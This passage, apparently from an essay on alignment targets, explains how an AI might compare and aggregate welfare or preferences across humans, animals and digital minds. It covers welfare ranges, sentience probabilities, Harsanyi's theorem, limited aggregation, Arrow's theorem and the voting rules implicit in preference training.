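| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 | 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 | 1.471 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 | 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 | 1.149 |

To see how a welfare range works, suppose human welfare ranges from −50 to 50 and chicken welfare from −5 to 5. If a chicken in a conventional cage is halfway to its worst state, its welfare is −2.5. If it would be a quarter of the way there without a cage, leaving the cage improves its welfare by 1.25 points, which is 2.5% of the distance from neutral to the human best. This assumes that an animal's best state is as good as its worst state is bad. If chicken welfare ranged from −9 to 1, the range would still be 10 points wide, but the same reform would improve the chicken's welfare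 by 2.25 points.

The middle estimate for chickens concerns how intense feelings are at a given moment and leaves out how long each animal lives, so it does not mean that three chickens are worth one person. It also assumes that welfare consists only of pleasure and pain. Rethink Priorities thinks dropping this assumption might cut the animal figures by about two thirds.

Critics object that bees score higher than salmon, which Rethink Priorities also finds implausible. It kept the result because it saw only arbitrary ways to adjust the scores. A more serious weakness is that nobody can check the estimates against an independent measurement. The models also treat each trait as present or absent, though many come in degrees. Rethink Priorities describes the numbers as placeholders, and the high estimate for chickens is more than 400 times the low one.

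Digital minds are even harder to place on the same scale. Chicken and human brains have a common origin and do similar jobs, which is some reason to think that similar traits go with similar feelings. A digital mind might behave the same way as an animal for entirely different reasons. Even if more information processing meant stronger feelings in animals, the same amount of processing in a computer might produce much stronger feelings, or none.

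Researchers can ask a digital mind whether it has feelings, which they can't do with a chicken. For now its answers are weak evidence, because a system trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any, and its developers can train it to affirm or deny them. The answers would be stronger evidence if researchers could check them against what happens inside the system.

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to put all welfare on one scale, because each form of life has its own standards of going well. If so, a human's welfare and a digital mind's could not be measured in the same units, and the total for M would be meaningless. One could still say that the humans in M are worse off than those in H, and that the digital minds have good lives by their own standards, but not which outcome is better overall.

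Even if an exchange rate exists, uncertainty about its size causes a puzzle called the two envelopes problem. Suppose one point of digital welfare is equally likely to be worth ten human points or a tenth of one. Its expected value is then 5.05 human points. But a human point is also equally likely to be worth a tenth of a digital point or ten, so its expected value is 5.05 digital points. Each kind of welfare seems to be worth about five times the other. One proposed solution is to use the human unit, since people know human experience at first hand, but a digital mind could make the same case for its own unit.

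Forecasters already rely on comparisons between digital and human welfare. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked experts how long after the first digital mind the combined welfare capacity of all digital minds would match that of a thousand, a million, a billion or a trillion humans. They acknowledge that the question assumes at least a rough common scale for welfare.

A rough comparison of human and digital welfare may be good enough for some choices. Humans have 10¹¹ fewer points in total in M than in H, and the gain in M goes to a trillion digital minds. Each digital life has a stated welfare of 20, but M would have the greater total as long as each was worth more than a tenth of a human point.

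### Multiplying by the probability of sentience

We have assumed so far that the digital minds in M have welfare. Now suppose that they have it only with probability *p*, and that without it they add nothing to the total. Since they are all of one kind, either all of them have it or none do. The expected total of M is then 7 × 10¹¹ + *p* × 2 × 10¹³, and the total of H is 8 × 10¹¹. M has the higher expected total when *p* × 2 × 10¹³ is more than 10¹¹, or when *p* is above 0.5%.

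A one in 200 chance is a low bar. MINT Research's *AI Welfare* reports surveys in which experts gave at least a 4.5% chance that conscious AI existed in 2025, and 50% that it would by 2050. These figures cover any AI, so the chance for one particular design could be much lower, but putting it below one in 200 would still take a lot of confidence.

Discounts for other doubts multiply in the same way. If *p* is 10% and a digital point is worth a tenth of a human one, the combined factor is 1%, and M still wins. If digital minds also have a fifth of a human's moral status, the factor falls to 0.2% and H wins. Three moderate discounts can therefore reverse a result that none would change alone.

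*The Moral Problem of Other Minds* (Sebo, 2018) compares multiplying by *p* with two simpler rules. An "incautionary" rule allows treating beings of uncertain sentience as if they felt nothing, and a precautionary rule requires treating them as sentient. Sebo finds the incautionary rule the least plausible. It would permit any treatment of a being that might well be in agony, as long as some doubt remained.

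But multiplying can give insects far more weight than humans. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a panel that represents each species in proportion to its numbers, its chance of being sentient and its degree of sentience. There are about 10¹⁹ insects. If they are 10% likely to have a millionth of a human's sentience, the panel would have about a hundred insect representatives for each human one. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong don't take sides between people who would conclude that insects deserve far more attention and those who would conclude that something is wrong with the multiplication.

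The philosopher Jonathan Birch defends the precautionary rule with the case of a patient whose doctors intubated her without sedation for months because they wrongly thought she was unconscious. He argues that treating something unfeeling as sentient often does less harm than treating a sentient being as unfeeling. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong answer that caution alone does not determine which mistake to avoid, since a ban on fishing protects fish that may feel pain at the expense of people who certainly have interests. *Moral uncertainty and our relationships with unknown minds* also contains an argument that including too many beings may be riskier than including too few. Outcome Z illustrates this risk, because if its minds feel nothing, the AI has killed every human and left a world without any welfare.

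A designer might be cautious only about suffering, by counting possible pain in full and multiplying only possible happiness by *p*. This makes little difference in S because the happy minds are so numerous. Under ordinary multiplication, S beats H when *p* is above about 0.09%, and counting the victims' pain in full raises that threshold only to 0.2%.

Clatterbuck instead explores forms of risk aversion. In her main example, a donor can either spare 100 million shrimp a small amount of suffering or greatly improve the lives of 1,000 people, and shrimp have a 10% chance of being sentient. Helping the shrimp has an expected benefit of 100,000 units, compared with 40,000 for helping the people. But a donor who dislikes achieving nothing might square the probability of success, so that 10% becomes 1%. Helping the shrimp then scores 10,000, so the donor would help the people.

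By contrast, a donor who most wants to avoid the worst case favours the shrimp even more strongly, because the worst case is that millions of them are suffering and nobody helps. In M, the digital minds don't exist until the AI creates them, so the worst case is that humans give up 10 points each for machines that feel nothing. Both kinds of aversion therefore favour H, and squaring *p* raises the threshold for M from 0.5% to about 7%.

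Clatterbuck uses squaring only as an illustration, and nothing shows that it is the right penalty. Critics also object that a donor who hates achieving nothing cares about her own role rather than how the world goes. Clatterbuck replies that the number of possible futures an action would improve can matter for its own sake, as well as how much it would improve the best of them.

She also considers people who distrust probabilities with little evidence behind them. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in half of 1,000 flips has better grounds for betting on a 50% chance of heads than someone who guesses 50% out of ignorance. Any value of *p* for digital minds is more like the guess. A person who dislikes such bets could favour beings who are more certainly sentient, or fund research before deciding. An AI that keeps the humans alive while it investigates can still create digital minds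 later, but if it brings about Z and *p* turns out to be zero, nobody will be left to benefit from the discovery.

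## Adding up welfare when the same beings exist either way

Even if the designers have agreed whose welfare counts and have put it on one scale, the AI still needs a rule for combining the scores. One timetable at the clinic might save thirty-nine patients ten minutes of waiting each, while another saves the fortieth patient a day of pain. The same forty people exist under both timetables, so the only question is how to weigh gains for some against losses for others.

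Adding up welfare is the obvious rule, but utilitarians long used it without much argument. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that even John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick took it for granted, and credit the economist John Harsanyi with the first compelling case for it, in a 1955 paper.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It has three premises:

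1. For each individual, the ranking of prospects as better or worse for that individual obeys expected utility theory.
2. The overall ranking of prospects obeys it too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This premise is called ex-ante Pareto.

Expected utility theory gives each outcome a number, its utility, and ranks prospects by their average utility, weighted by probability. It assumes that the ranking meets four conditions. The ranking must be complete, meaning it covers every pair of prospects, and transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Independence requires that mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others never changes which is better. Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that any chance of them,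 however small, outweighs any gain.

These premises imply that overall value is a weighted sum of individual utilities, *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *aₙuₙ*, with every weight above zero.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use an example about fruit to show why. Suppose Ana and Ben each get one piece, and both like bananas most and coconuts least. Ana's utility for an apple is 0.8, which means an apple is exactly as good for her as a gamble with an 80% chance of a banana and a 20% chance of a coconut. Ben's utility for a strawberry is 0.4. On the overall scale, two coconuts score 0 and two bananas score 1. A banana for one person and a coconut for the other scores 0.5, whoever gets the banana.

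1. If Ben gets a coconut for certain, only Ana's prospects matter. An apple for her is as good as an 80% chance of a banana, so the pair (apple, coconut) scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.
2. By the same reasoning, (coconut, strawberry) scores 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.
3. Now compare two coin flips. One gives (apple, strawberry) on heads and two coconuts on tails. The other gives (apple, coconut) on heads and (coconut, strawberry) on tails. Under both, Ana has a half chance of an apple and Ben has a half chance of a strawberry. The flips are equally good for each of them, so by ex-ante Pareto they are equally good overall.
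4. The second flip scores half of 0.4 plus half of 0.2, which is 0.3. The first must score the same. Since its tails side is worth nothing, (apple, strawberry) must score 0.6, the sum of the two separate scores.

The equal weights of 0.5 were an extra assumption, and the three premises alone would allow Ana to count for nine times as much as Ben. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk rule out such unequal weights with a principle of impartiality, under which swapping who has which level of welfare makes an outcome neither better nor worse.

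### Fairness and equality

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the theorem ignores fairness. Suppose an AI has one dose of a drug, and Ana and Ben need it equally. Giving it to Ana is as good as giving it to Ben, so by Independence, flipping a coin to decide is no better than giving it to Ana. But many people think the coin flip is better because it gives Ben a chance. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves lists this objection among the doubts about whether an overall ranking must obey conditions that seem reasonable for one person's choices.

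A defender of the theorem can count the unfairness as part of the outcome. If it is bad for Ben to lose the drug without having had a chance, his welfare is lower when nobody flips a coin, so total welfare is higher with the flip. This keeps Independence, but the designers then need a number for how bad the unfairness is. A defender can also point out that once the coin has landed for Ana, the AI again has a dose that it could give her or flip for. If flipping is always better, it should flip again, and so on forever. Diamond's supporters can answer that Ben has now had his chance, but that makes the value of an outcome depend on how it came about as well as on everyone's welfare.

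An AI that adds up welfare could flip a coin whenever two options tie, without lowering the total. The disagreement matters when the options are nearly tied, because the AI would then have to give up some welfare to be fair.

Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a reason to reject ex-ante Pareto. In step 3 above, one coin flip always leaves Ana and Ben in similar positions, while the other always leaves one of them with a coconut and the other with something better. An egalitarian may prefer the flip with the more equal results, but must then say that one prospect is worse than another although it is worse for nobody.

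### What the utilities measure

The most influential objection to Harsanyi's theorem accepts its premises but denies that the result is utilitarianism. Harsanyi derives utilities from comparisons between gambles. Suppose a certain welfare of 25 is exactly as good for Ana as a coin flip between 0 and 100. Her utility at 25 must then be halfway between her utilities at 0 and 100, as it is if utility is the square root of welfare (5 is halfway between 0 and 10). If everyone is like Ana, having two people at 25 is exactly as good as having one at 100 and one at 0, although the unequal pair has twice as much total welfare. An AI that follows the theorem would add utilities, which could give a different answer from adding welfare.

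Amartya Sen raised this objection, and the economist John Weymark later formalised it. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark traces it to the claim that the theory behind Harsanyi's utilities gives only a ranking, whereas utilitarianism requires a measure of how much better one option is than another.

One way to close the gap is to assume that a prospect is exactly as good for someone as the welfare they can expect from it. The coin flip between 0 and 100 would then be as good for Ana as a guaranteed 50. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk admit that this looks implausible at first, because it makes staking all one's welfare on double or nothing as good as keeping it. They defend it indirectly, arguing that impartiality requires everyone to have the same attitude to risk, and that risk neutrality is the natural choice because it is symmetrical.

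Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) instead start with someone who already ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare. They assume this ranking can be extended to risky prospects in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. Anyone else who meets the conditions must then rank outcomes by a weighted version of the same total. This helps people who already believe in adding welfare, but someone who started with a different ranking could probably argue the same way.

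Greaves thinks Sen and Weymark are arguing about what the word "welfare" means. Someone who says one box is twice the size of another might mean its height or its volume, and the boxes themselves don't determine which. In Greaves's view, "welfare" was similarly vague before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to use gambles to give it a precise meaning. On that definition, the life that scored 25 for Ana should have scored 50.

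Greaves's answer is the most useful for a designer because it shows that one must know how scores were made before choosing a rule for combining them. If they come from gambles, Harsanyi's argument supports adding them. If they come from surveys or from measuring pleasure, the designer still has to choose how much a point matters at each level. Harsanyi's premises also tie an AI's attitude to risk to its priority for the badly off. An AI that avoids gambling with each person's welfare must also give this priority, while one that adds plain welfare must treat a certain 50 and a coin flip between 0 and 100 as equally good for a person.

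### Sum, priority and leximin

The main rules rank outcomes using the welfare levels of the *n* beings in them, written *w*₁ to *wₙ*. The sum ranks outcomes by *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *wₙ*. Prioritarianism ranks them by *g*(*w*₁) + *g*(*w*₂) + … + *g*(*wₙ*), where *g* always rises with welfare but rises more slowly at higher levels, so a point of welfare matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Leximin ranks one outcome above another if its worst-off member has more welfare. If the worst off are level, it compares the next worst off, and so on.

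Suppose an AI can move one point from someone at 100 to someone at 4. The total stays the same, so an AI that maximizes the sum is indifferent. If *g* is the square root, the poorer person's score rises from √4 to √5, a gain of 0.236, while the richer person's drops from √100 to √99, a loss of 0.050. The prioritarian and leximin AIs both make the transfer.

The rules differ more when helping one person takes more from another than it gives. The table shows how much the person at 100 could lose before each rule stopped favouring a one-point gain for the person at 4. It also applies the rules to outcome S, assuming that all its minds already exist and that the AI can raise the 10 billion victims from −100 to 0 by taking an equal amount from each of the ten trillion happy minds. Negative numbers have no real square root, so the prioritarian figure for S uses *g*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−*w*/100).

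| Rule | Acceptable loss to the person at 100 | Acceptable loss to each happy mind in S |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 0.1 |
| Prioritarianism | about 4.7 | about 0.42 |
| Leximin | just under 96 | just under 190 |

If the rescue lowered each happy mind's welfare by 0.2 points, an AI that maximised the sum would leave 10 billion minds in a terrible state. Leximin errs in the opposite direction. It would push ten trillion minds from 90 down to −99 to rescue a group a thousandth of that size, because the worst off would then be at −99 instead of −100. Prioritarianism avoids both results here, but only because of how sharply *g* curves. It behaves like the sum if *g* is close to a straight line and approaches leximin as *g* curves more sharply, and the formula does not fix how curved *g* should be.

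### Many small benefits against one grave harm

A prioritarian AI would still let someone die to spare enough people a headache, however steep the curve. Each headache has some weight above zero, so enough of them outweigh any finite loss. This follows from what Rusonik and Gilboa (2025), in *Population Ethics*, call the Archimedean axiom, the assumption that enough repetitions of any improvement can make up for any loss. Under this axiom, if $1,100 a month is better than $1,000, then enough people getting the extra $100 can make up for someone's death. They think the axiom is less objectionable when no extreme outcomes are at stake, and use it to judge where adding welfare is reasonable.

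*Should the Numbers Count?* (Taurek, 1977) rejects adding welfare across people altogether. The philosopher John Taurek considers someone who has enough of a drug to save either one person who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each, and says he would flip a coin. Most people would save the five because they think five deaths are worse than one. Taurek imagines that the drug belongs to the one, David, who asks "Worse for whom?" David's death is worse for David, and the death of each of the five is worse for that person, but nobody suffers five deaths. Taurek applies the same reasoning to pain. A thousand people's mild headaches do not give anyone a migraine, because "suffering is not additive in this way".

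Parfit (1978) replies in *Innumerate Ethics* that this confuses how a harm feels with how bad it is. If one person's pain is bad, the same pain in two people is worse, even though nobody feels both. Equal concern for everyone also favours saving the five, since each additional life is another claim of equal value. This seems right when the harms are equal, because flipping a coin to decide whether to save one person or a million would give the million deaths no more weight than the one. But it does not follow that enough headaches can be as bad as a death.

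Thomas Scanlon's best-known case, from *What We Owe to Each Other*, is about unequal harms. Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room with a mashed hand, receiving extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match. The match has an hour left, and his injury will not get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. Bertram (2006), who quotes the passage in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, jokes that the example fails as an appeal to common moral convictions.

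Scanlon still allows numbers to matter when the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turns this idea into a rule called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim to help, which is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. Under this rule, the AI should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by strength. Views like this, called limited aggregation, let enough cases of paraplegia outweigh a death but don't let any number of headaches do so.

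The rule needs a principled way to tell which claims are relevant. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, derives one from how far a person may decently favour himself. Someone may use his own medicine to prevent his own paraplegia rather than save a stranger's life, but he may not do so to cure a headache. Paraplegia is therefore relevant when a life is at stake, and a headache is not. This gives the distinction a basis beyond the verdicts it was meant to explain, although people will disagree about how selfish one may decently be.

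In an online survey of 532 people that Voorhoeve reports, 63.9% gave the limited pattern of answers about paraplegia, headaches and death. Most were philosophy students or philosophers who had chosen to take part, so the figure is weak evidence of the public's views. *Healthy Nails versus Long Lives* (Voorhoeve, 2020) also reviews a general-population survey comparing quadriplegia with lesser paralysis. About a fifth of the answers fitted the limited pattern, and Voorhoeve treats that share as a minimum because even the lesser harms were serious.

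A Dutch advisory council proposed a similar rule for public health spending. Conditions that took less than a tenth of a healthy year from a patient annually, such as a fungal infection of the toenails, would get no public money. Above that threshold, the number of patients counted, so preventing 12 cases of paraplegia in 20-year-olds would take priority over saving one 20-year-old's life. The government first rejected the plan, but a later coalition endorsed it in outline in 2012.

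### Choices that go round in a circle

Limited aggregation has trouble with chains of harms that each differ only moderately from the next. Suppose an AI can do one of four things: prevent one death, save a thousand people from losing a limb, save a million from a broken finger, or spare a billion a headache. Taking the options two at a time, a limited view could judge as follows:

- A lost limb is relevant to death, so the AI should save the thousand limbs rather than the life.
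- A broken finger is relevant to a lost limb, so it should save the million fingers rather than the limbs.
- A headache is relevant to a broken finger, so it should prevent the billion headaches rather than save the fingers.
- A headache is not relevant to death, so it should save the life rather than prevent the headaches.

These judgments form a cycle. If the AI switched plans whenever it judged another one better, and each switch used up some medicine, it could end up with its original plan and less medicine. A designer also could not express these judgments by scoring the four outcomes, because each score would have to be higher than the one before it and the first would have to be higher than the last.

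Someone who believes in adding up welfare can use the same chain to argue that preventing a billion headaches is better than saving a life. This follows if each of the first three judgments is right and "better than" is transitive. Anyone who disagrees must reject a step in the chain or deny that it is about which outcome is better.

Tomlin (2017), in *On limited aggregation*, finds the second answer convincing. Voorhoeve's rule is about whom to help, and there is no general reason to expect "ought to be chosen over" to be transitive. Even a utilitarian's choices between pairs of candidates for a prize can form a cycle if one candidate would be especially upset to lose to a particular rival. The philosopher Larry Temkin, by contrast, applies limited aggregation to which outcomes are better, so he has to consider giving up the claim that "better than" is transitive.

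Voorhoeve's rule gives a definite answer when all four options are available. Death is the strongest claim and only lost limbs are relevant to it, so the AI saves the limbs. But if saving the life becomes impossible, broken fingers become relevant and the AI saves the fingers instead. Critics find it absurd that the AI's choice should depend on whether it can save someone it would not save anyway.

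Voorhoeve compares this with a promise. You have a spare room and may keep it empty, though it would be admirable to take in an asylum seeker. Then a friend asks to stay, and you have promised that he can. You may no longer keep the room empty, but you may still give it to the asylum seeker instead of your friend. In the same way, a person's claim to life can rule out saving fingers without requiring the AI to save that person. The comparison shows that this pattern can make sense, but it does not help an AI that faces its options one at a time. That AI would need to choose a whole plan in advance and stick to it.

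Tomlin raises a different objection, that adding the same claims to both sides can reverse the choice. Suppose ten severely impaired people together outweigh one dying person, so the AI should help the ten. Now add ten people with mild impairments to each side. Mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment but not to death. If the AI compares each claim with the strongest one on the other side, the new claims on the dying person's side count and the identical claims on the other side do not, so the AI could now have to help the dying person's side instead.

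The philosopher Joe Horton argues that every limited view faces one of two bad results. On some views, when two groups both gain claims, the losing group can become the winner even though the claims it gains are fewer and weaker than its rival's. On others, combining two losing groups, and combining the two groups that beat them, can make the losers win. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, answers that the first result is devastating but can be avoided, and that the second is tolerable, though unavoidable. The second result is less tolerable in an AI that makes millions of decisions, because its answers could depend on whether it makes those decisions separately or in batches.

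A fixed threshold, like the Dutch council's, avoids the circle. If limbs and fingers are above the threshold and headaches below, no number of headaches can outweigh a finger, and the chain stops there. But then one harm just above the threshold outweighs any number of harms just below it, even if patients can barely tell the two apart.

### Small choices for a billion people

Suppose an AI decides which painkiller will be standard for a billion people, each with a welfare of 60. A new drug works slightly faster, adding a millionth of a point to each person's welfare, but it kills one user in 100 million. The risk to each user is tiny, but across the whole population the AI should expect ten deaths, and the chance that nobody dies is about one in 22,000.

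An AI that maximises the sum of welfare switches to the new drug, because the users gain a total of 1,000 points and those who die lose 600. The prioritarian AI adds up square roots of welfare, which makes the gains about 65 and the losses about 77, so it keeps the old drug. The leximin AI also keeps the old drug, and would even if the new one gave every survivor 30 more points.

An AI using Voorhoeve's rule needs a way to decide whether to apply it to people's prospects or to how they end up. Each user's risk of death lowers their expected welfare by 0.0000006 points, less than the 0.000001 points gained. If the AI compares prospects, the loss and gain are similar in size, so it switches. If it compares results, it refuses, because ten people would die so that others could have a trivial benefit. Voorhoeve thinks a plausible theory should attend to both, but does not give a formula for combining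 them. Ex-ante Pareto supports using prospects, and it is hard to justify denying a billion people a drug that is a good bet for each of them. Whether it is a good bet depends on their attitude to risk, though, and someone who valued welfare by its square root would turn it down.

At this scale, almost every option, including doing nothing, leads to some deaths. If the AI looks only at results, small benefits are irrelevant nearly all the time, and it would put all its resources into preventing grave harms. Daniel Hausman and other critics raise a similar objection, pointing out that health systems do treat minor ailments. Voorhoeve replies that minor ailments can become serious. A cold can turn into a life-threatening lung infection, and in a large population this is almost certain to happen to somebody. Treating colds can therefore satisfy a few very strong claims as well as many weak ones.

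Voorhoeve adds that people may be willing to pay more into a system that also treats their minor ailments, in which case those treatments take nothing from the dying. When the budget is fixed, they do. In 1990, officials in Oregon ranked capping teeth above treating fatal appendicitis on grounds of cost-effectiveness, and the public was outraged. An AI that charges for small conveniences could provide them without taking anything from those in greatest need, while one that divides up a fixed supply of medicine or computing power would face the same conflict as Oregon.

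The AI must also decide how many of its choices to judge together. A million choices like the one about the painkiller would give each person a 1% risk of death and each survivor a whole point, which might be enough to count. All of these verdicts also depend on knowing about the rare harm. A trial with 50,000 patients would almost certainly miss a complication that kills one person in 100 million.

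## Combining what people want

Under many specifications, including CEV, an AI combines people's wishes instead of their welfare. Designers then don't need a theory of what makes a life go well, and people can ask for things that have little to do with their own lives, such as justice or the survival of a forest. Arbital illustrates the task with two people who ask for juice when you can bring only one kind. You would look for a kind they both like. If there were none, you would look for kinds that one likes and the other doesn't mind, and flip a coin to decide who gets their way.

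An AI that chooses a future for 8 billion people needs a more exact rule. It also faces a difficulty that doesn't arise in the juice example. Ana's welfare concerns only Ana, but her wishes can be about Ben, and she may wish him harm.

### Arrow's theorem

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara vote on three of the four outcomes. Ana ranks them H, M, S, Ben ranks them M, S, H, and Cara ranks them S, H, M. Two of them prefer H to M, two prefer M to S, and two prefer S to H, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

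In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that majority voting is not the only rule in trouble. His theorem is about rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. It shows that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

1. Whatever rankings people have, the group ranking is complete and has no circles.
2. If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
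3. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
4. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always become the group's.

Majority voting fails the first condition. The Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option that a voter ranks below it, fails the third. If three voters rank the options H, M, S and two rank them M, S, H, then H gets 6 points, M gets 7 and S gets 2, so M wins. If S drops out, H beats M by three votes to two, although nobody has changed their mind about H and M.

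The theorem covers only rules that use the order of people's preferences. Suppose the AI also knows how strong the preferences are:

| | H | M | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Cara | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 26 | 12 |

Adding scores removes the circle, and M wins. It also meets all four conditions, as long as the third now refers to people's scores for the two options. But the scores need a common unit. If Cara's are all ten times as large, S wins with 102, against 90 for H and 89 for M, and we can't tell from Cara's choices which set of numbers is right. Amartya Sen proved that Arrow's result still holds when we know the strength of each person's preferences but can't compare one person's with another's.

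A popular reply to *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), a post on the forum LessWrong, was that Harsanyi's theorem seems more relevant to CEV than Arrow's. That is a fair point if the AI can work out how people would rank gambles, but the theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person gets.

Designers could try to get the weights from the preferences themselves by rescaling everyone's scores in the same way, but this brings back part of Arrow's problem. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that any rescaling that respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator is vulnerable to lying and violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means the weights depend on which options are on the list.

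### The voting rule inside preference training

AI companies already combine people's wishes when they train models on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to score answers in a way that predicts those comparisons, and developers train the assistant to produce high-scoring answers. Although developers don't choose a voting rule, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that when raters disagree for reasons the data don't record, the scores rank answers by a rule called Borda count. This rule favors answers that would usually beat an alternative drawn at random.

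If the five voters above were raters, H would win 60% of its comparisons against either rival. M would win 40% of its comparisons against H and 100% against S, for an average of 70%. Training would therefore favour M, even though most raters prefer H. If the developers had never shown raters S, training would have favoured H.

Tarsney (2019) similarly objects that if the Borda count is used to combine moral theories, the winner depends on how one divides the possibilities into options. One could give each option a weight, so that splitting an option in two also splits its weight, but Tarsney doubts there is a natural way to set the weights. For an AI company, the weights come from whatever process generates the answers that raters see.

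Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score, so that developers can at least see where people disagree. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang later proved in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) that when users' preferences differ, standard preference training can serve them far worse on average than the best achievable result. Nash learning from human feedback, a method that compares answers head to head, has a much better worst case. It favours an answer that would win a majority against every other answer, if there is one.

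### A majority with a mild wish to do harm

A rule that always picks such an option is called a Condorcet rule. Thomas Cederborg discusses an AI that follows one in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025). Suppose 51% of people have a mild wish to hurt the other 49%. As long as that majority stays united, hurting the minority beats every alternative, so the AI would hurt them.

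If each of the 4.08 billion people in the majority gains 1 point from this and each of the 3.92 billion in the minority loses 100, the net loss is about 388 billion points. A Condorcet rule ignores the sizes of these gains and losses because it counts only who prefers what. Tarsney prefers a more refined Condorcet rule to the Borda count because it is less sensitive to how one divides up the options. The refined rule gives the same answer here, since it selects only the option that beats all the others when there is one.

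Majorities in real countries rarely go this far. They need the minority's cooperation, courts restrain them, and they may lose the next election. Majorities also break up. If the 51% only wanted the minority's property, the minority could offer a few of them a better deal and form a new majority. An AI with enough power removes the first three obstacles, and a better deal is unlikely to win over people who want to hurt others for its own sake. The case is therefore a good reason not to let a majority direct an AI that nobody can resist, though it doesn't show that majority voting is a bad way to run a country.

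### Giving everyone an equal say

A rule that adds up the strength of people's wishes would protect the minority here, provided nobody's scores are on an inflated scale. The simplest way to prevent inflated scales is range normalisation, which sets everyone's worst option at 0 and best at 1. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, object that this gives too much influence to anyone who sorts all options into "allowed" and "forbidden". Such a person has the full range from 0 to 1 at stake in many choices, while someone who thinks a few outcomes are wonderful, a few are dreadful and the rest are much alike has almost nothing at stake in an ordinary choice.

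Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mostly discuss moral theories, but think their arguments apply to people as well. They tentatively prefer variance normalisation, in which the AI rescales each person's scores to have a variance (the average squared distance from that person's mean score) of 1. This makes everyone's scores equally spread out, with the aim of giving each person an "equal say".

Cederborg thinks this rule sounds reasonable but is deeply problematic. To see why, suppose *K* options have equal weight, and Ana gives the only one she likes a score of 1 and the others 0.

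1. Her mean score is 1/*K*, and her variance is (1/*K*)(1 − 1/*K*).
2. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is √(*K* − 1)/*K*.
3. Dividing her scores by this gives her a variance of 1. The gap between her best and worst options is now *K*/√(*K* − 1), or about √*K*.

Ben likes half of the options and dislikes the other half. His standard deviation is 1/2, so his gap is 2 however many options there are.

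| Number of options | Ana's gap | People like Ben she can outvote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 10 | 5 |
| 10,000 | about 100 | 50 |
| 10¹² | about a million | 500,000 |
| 2.6 × 10²⁰ | about 16 billion | 8 billion |

Suppose the option Ana likes is the torture of everybody else. The 8 billion others all put it in their bad half, and there is another option that they all like. Once *K* passes about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options, the AI tortures them. Just 68 separate yes-or-no decisions are enough to produce that many options, since they have 2⁶⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁰, possible combinations.

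Ana gets this influence only if she cares about one exact combination of all 68 decisions. If she cares about just one decision, she likes half of the combinations and has the same gap as Ben. In general, if the options she likes make up a share *q* of the total weight, her gap is 1/√(*q*(1 − *q*)). A fanatic who wants heretics punished but doesn't mind what else happens likes a great many combinations, so *q* may not be tiny. She can outvote everyone only if *q* is below about 4 × 10⁻²¹.

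Ana's influence therefore depends heavily on how the designers count options. If they list her option in a million trivially different versions and don't split the others, *q* rises about a millionfold and her influence drops about a thousandfold. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* includes a test for such methods called "cloning indifference", which requires that duplicates of an option make no difference. Variance normalisation fails this test if every item on the list has equal weight.

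Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would weight options by the probabilities a decision-maker assigns before seeing any evidence. Different people would start with different probabilities, so the AI would have to use one set for everyone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that any method of combining people's preferences under uncertainty already needs a shared set. But whoever supplies the probabilities also decides how much power single-minded people have. An elaborate form of torture that would hardly ever come up might get a tiny weight, which would give more power to the people who want it.

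Designers could avoid assigning probabilities to every possible option by rescaling the scores separately for each decision. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that this again produces circular rankings, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

Ana's influence is partly justified. She has given up her say on everything else, and the same formula would give enormous weight to someone who only wanted to avoid one terrible option. But most people who dread torture also care about their work, their families and many other things, and each of these uses up some of their variance. The rule therefore favours narrow wishes over broad ones. An AI that could read minds would detect people who lied about having narrow wishes, but it would still give more influence to anyone who really came to have them.

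### A parliament with a delegate for everyone

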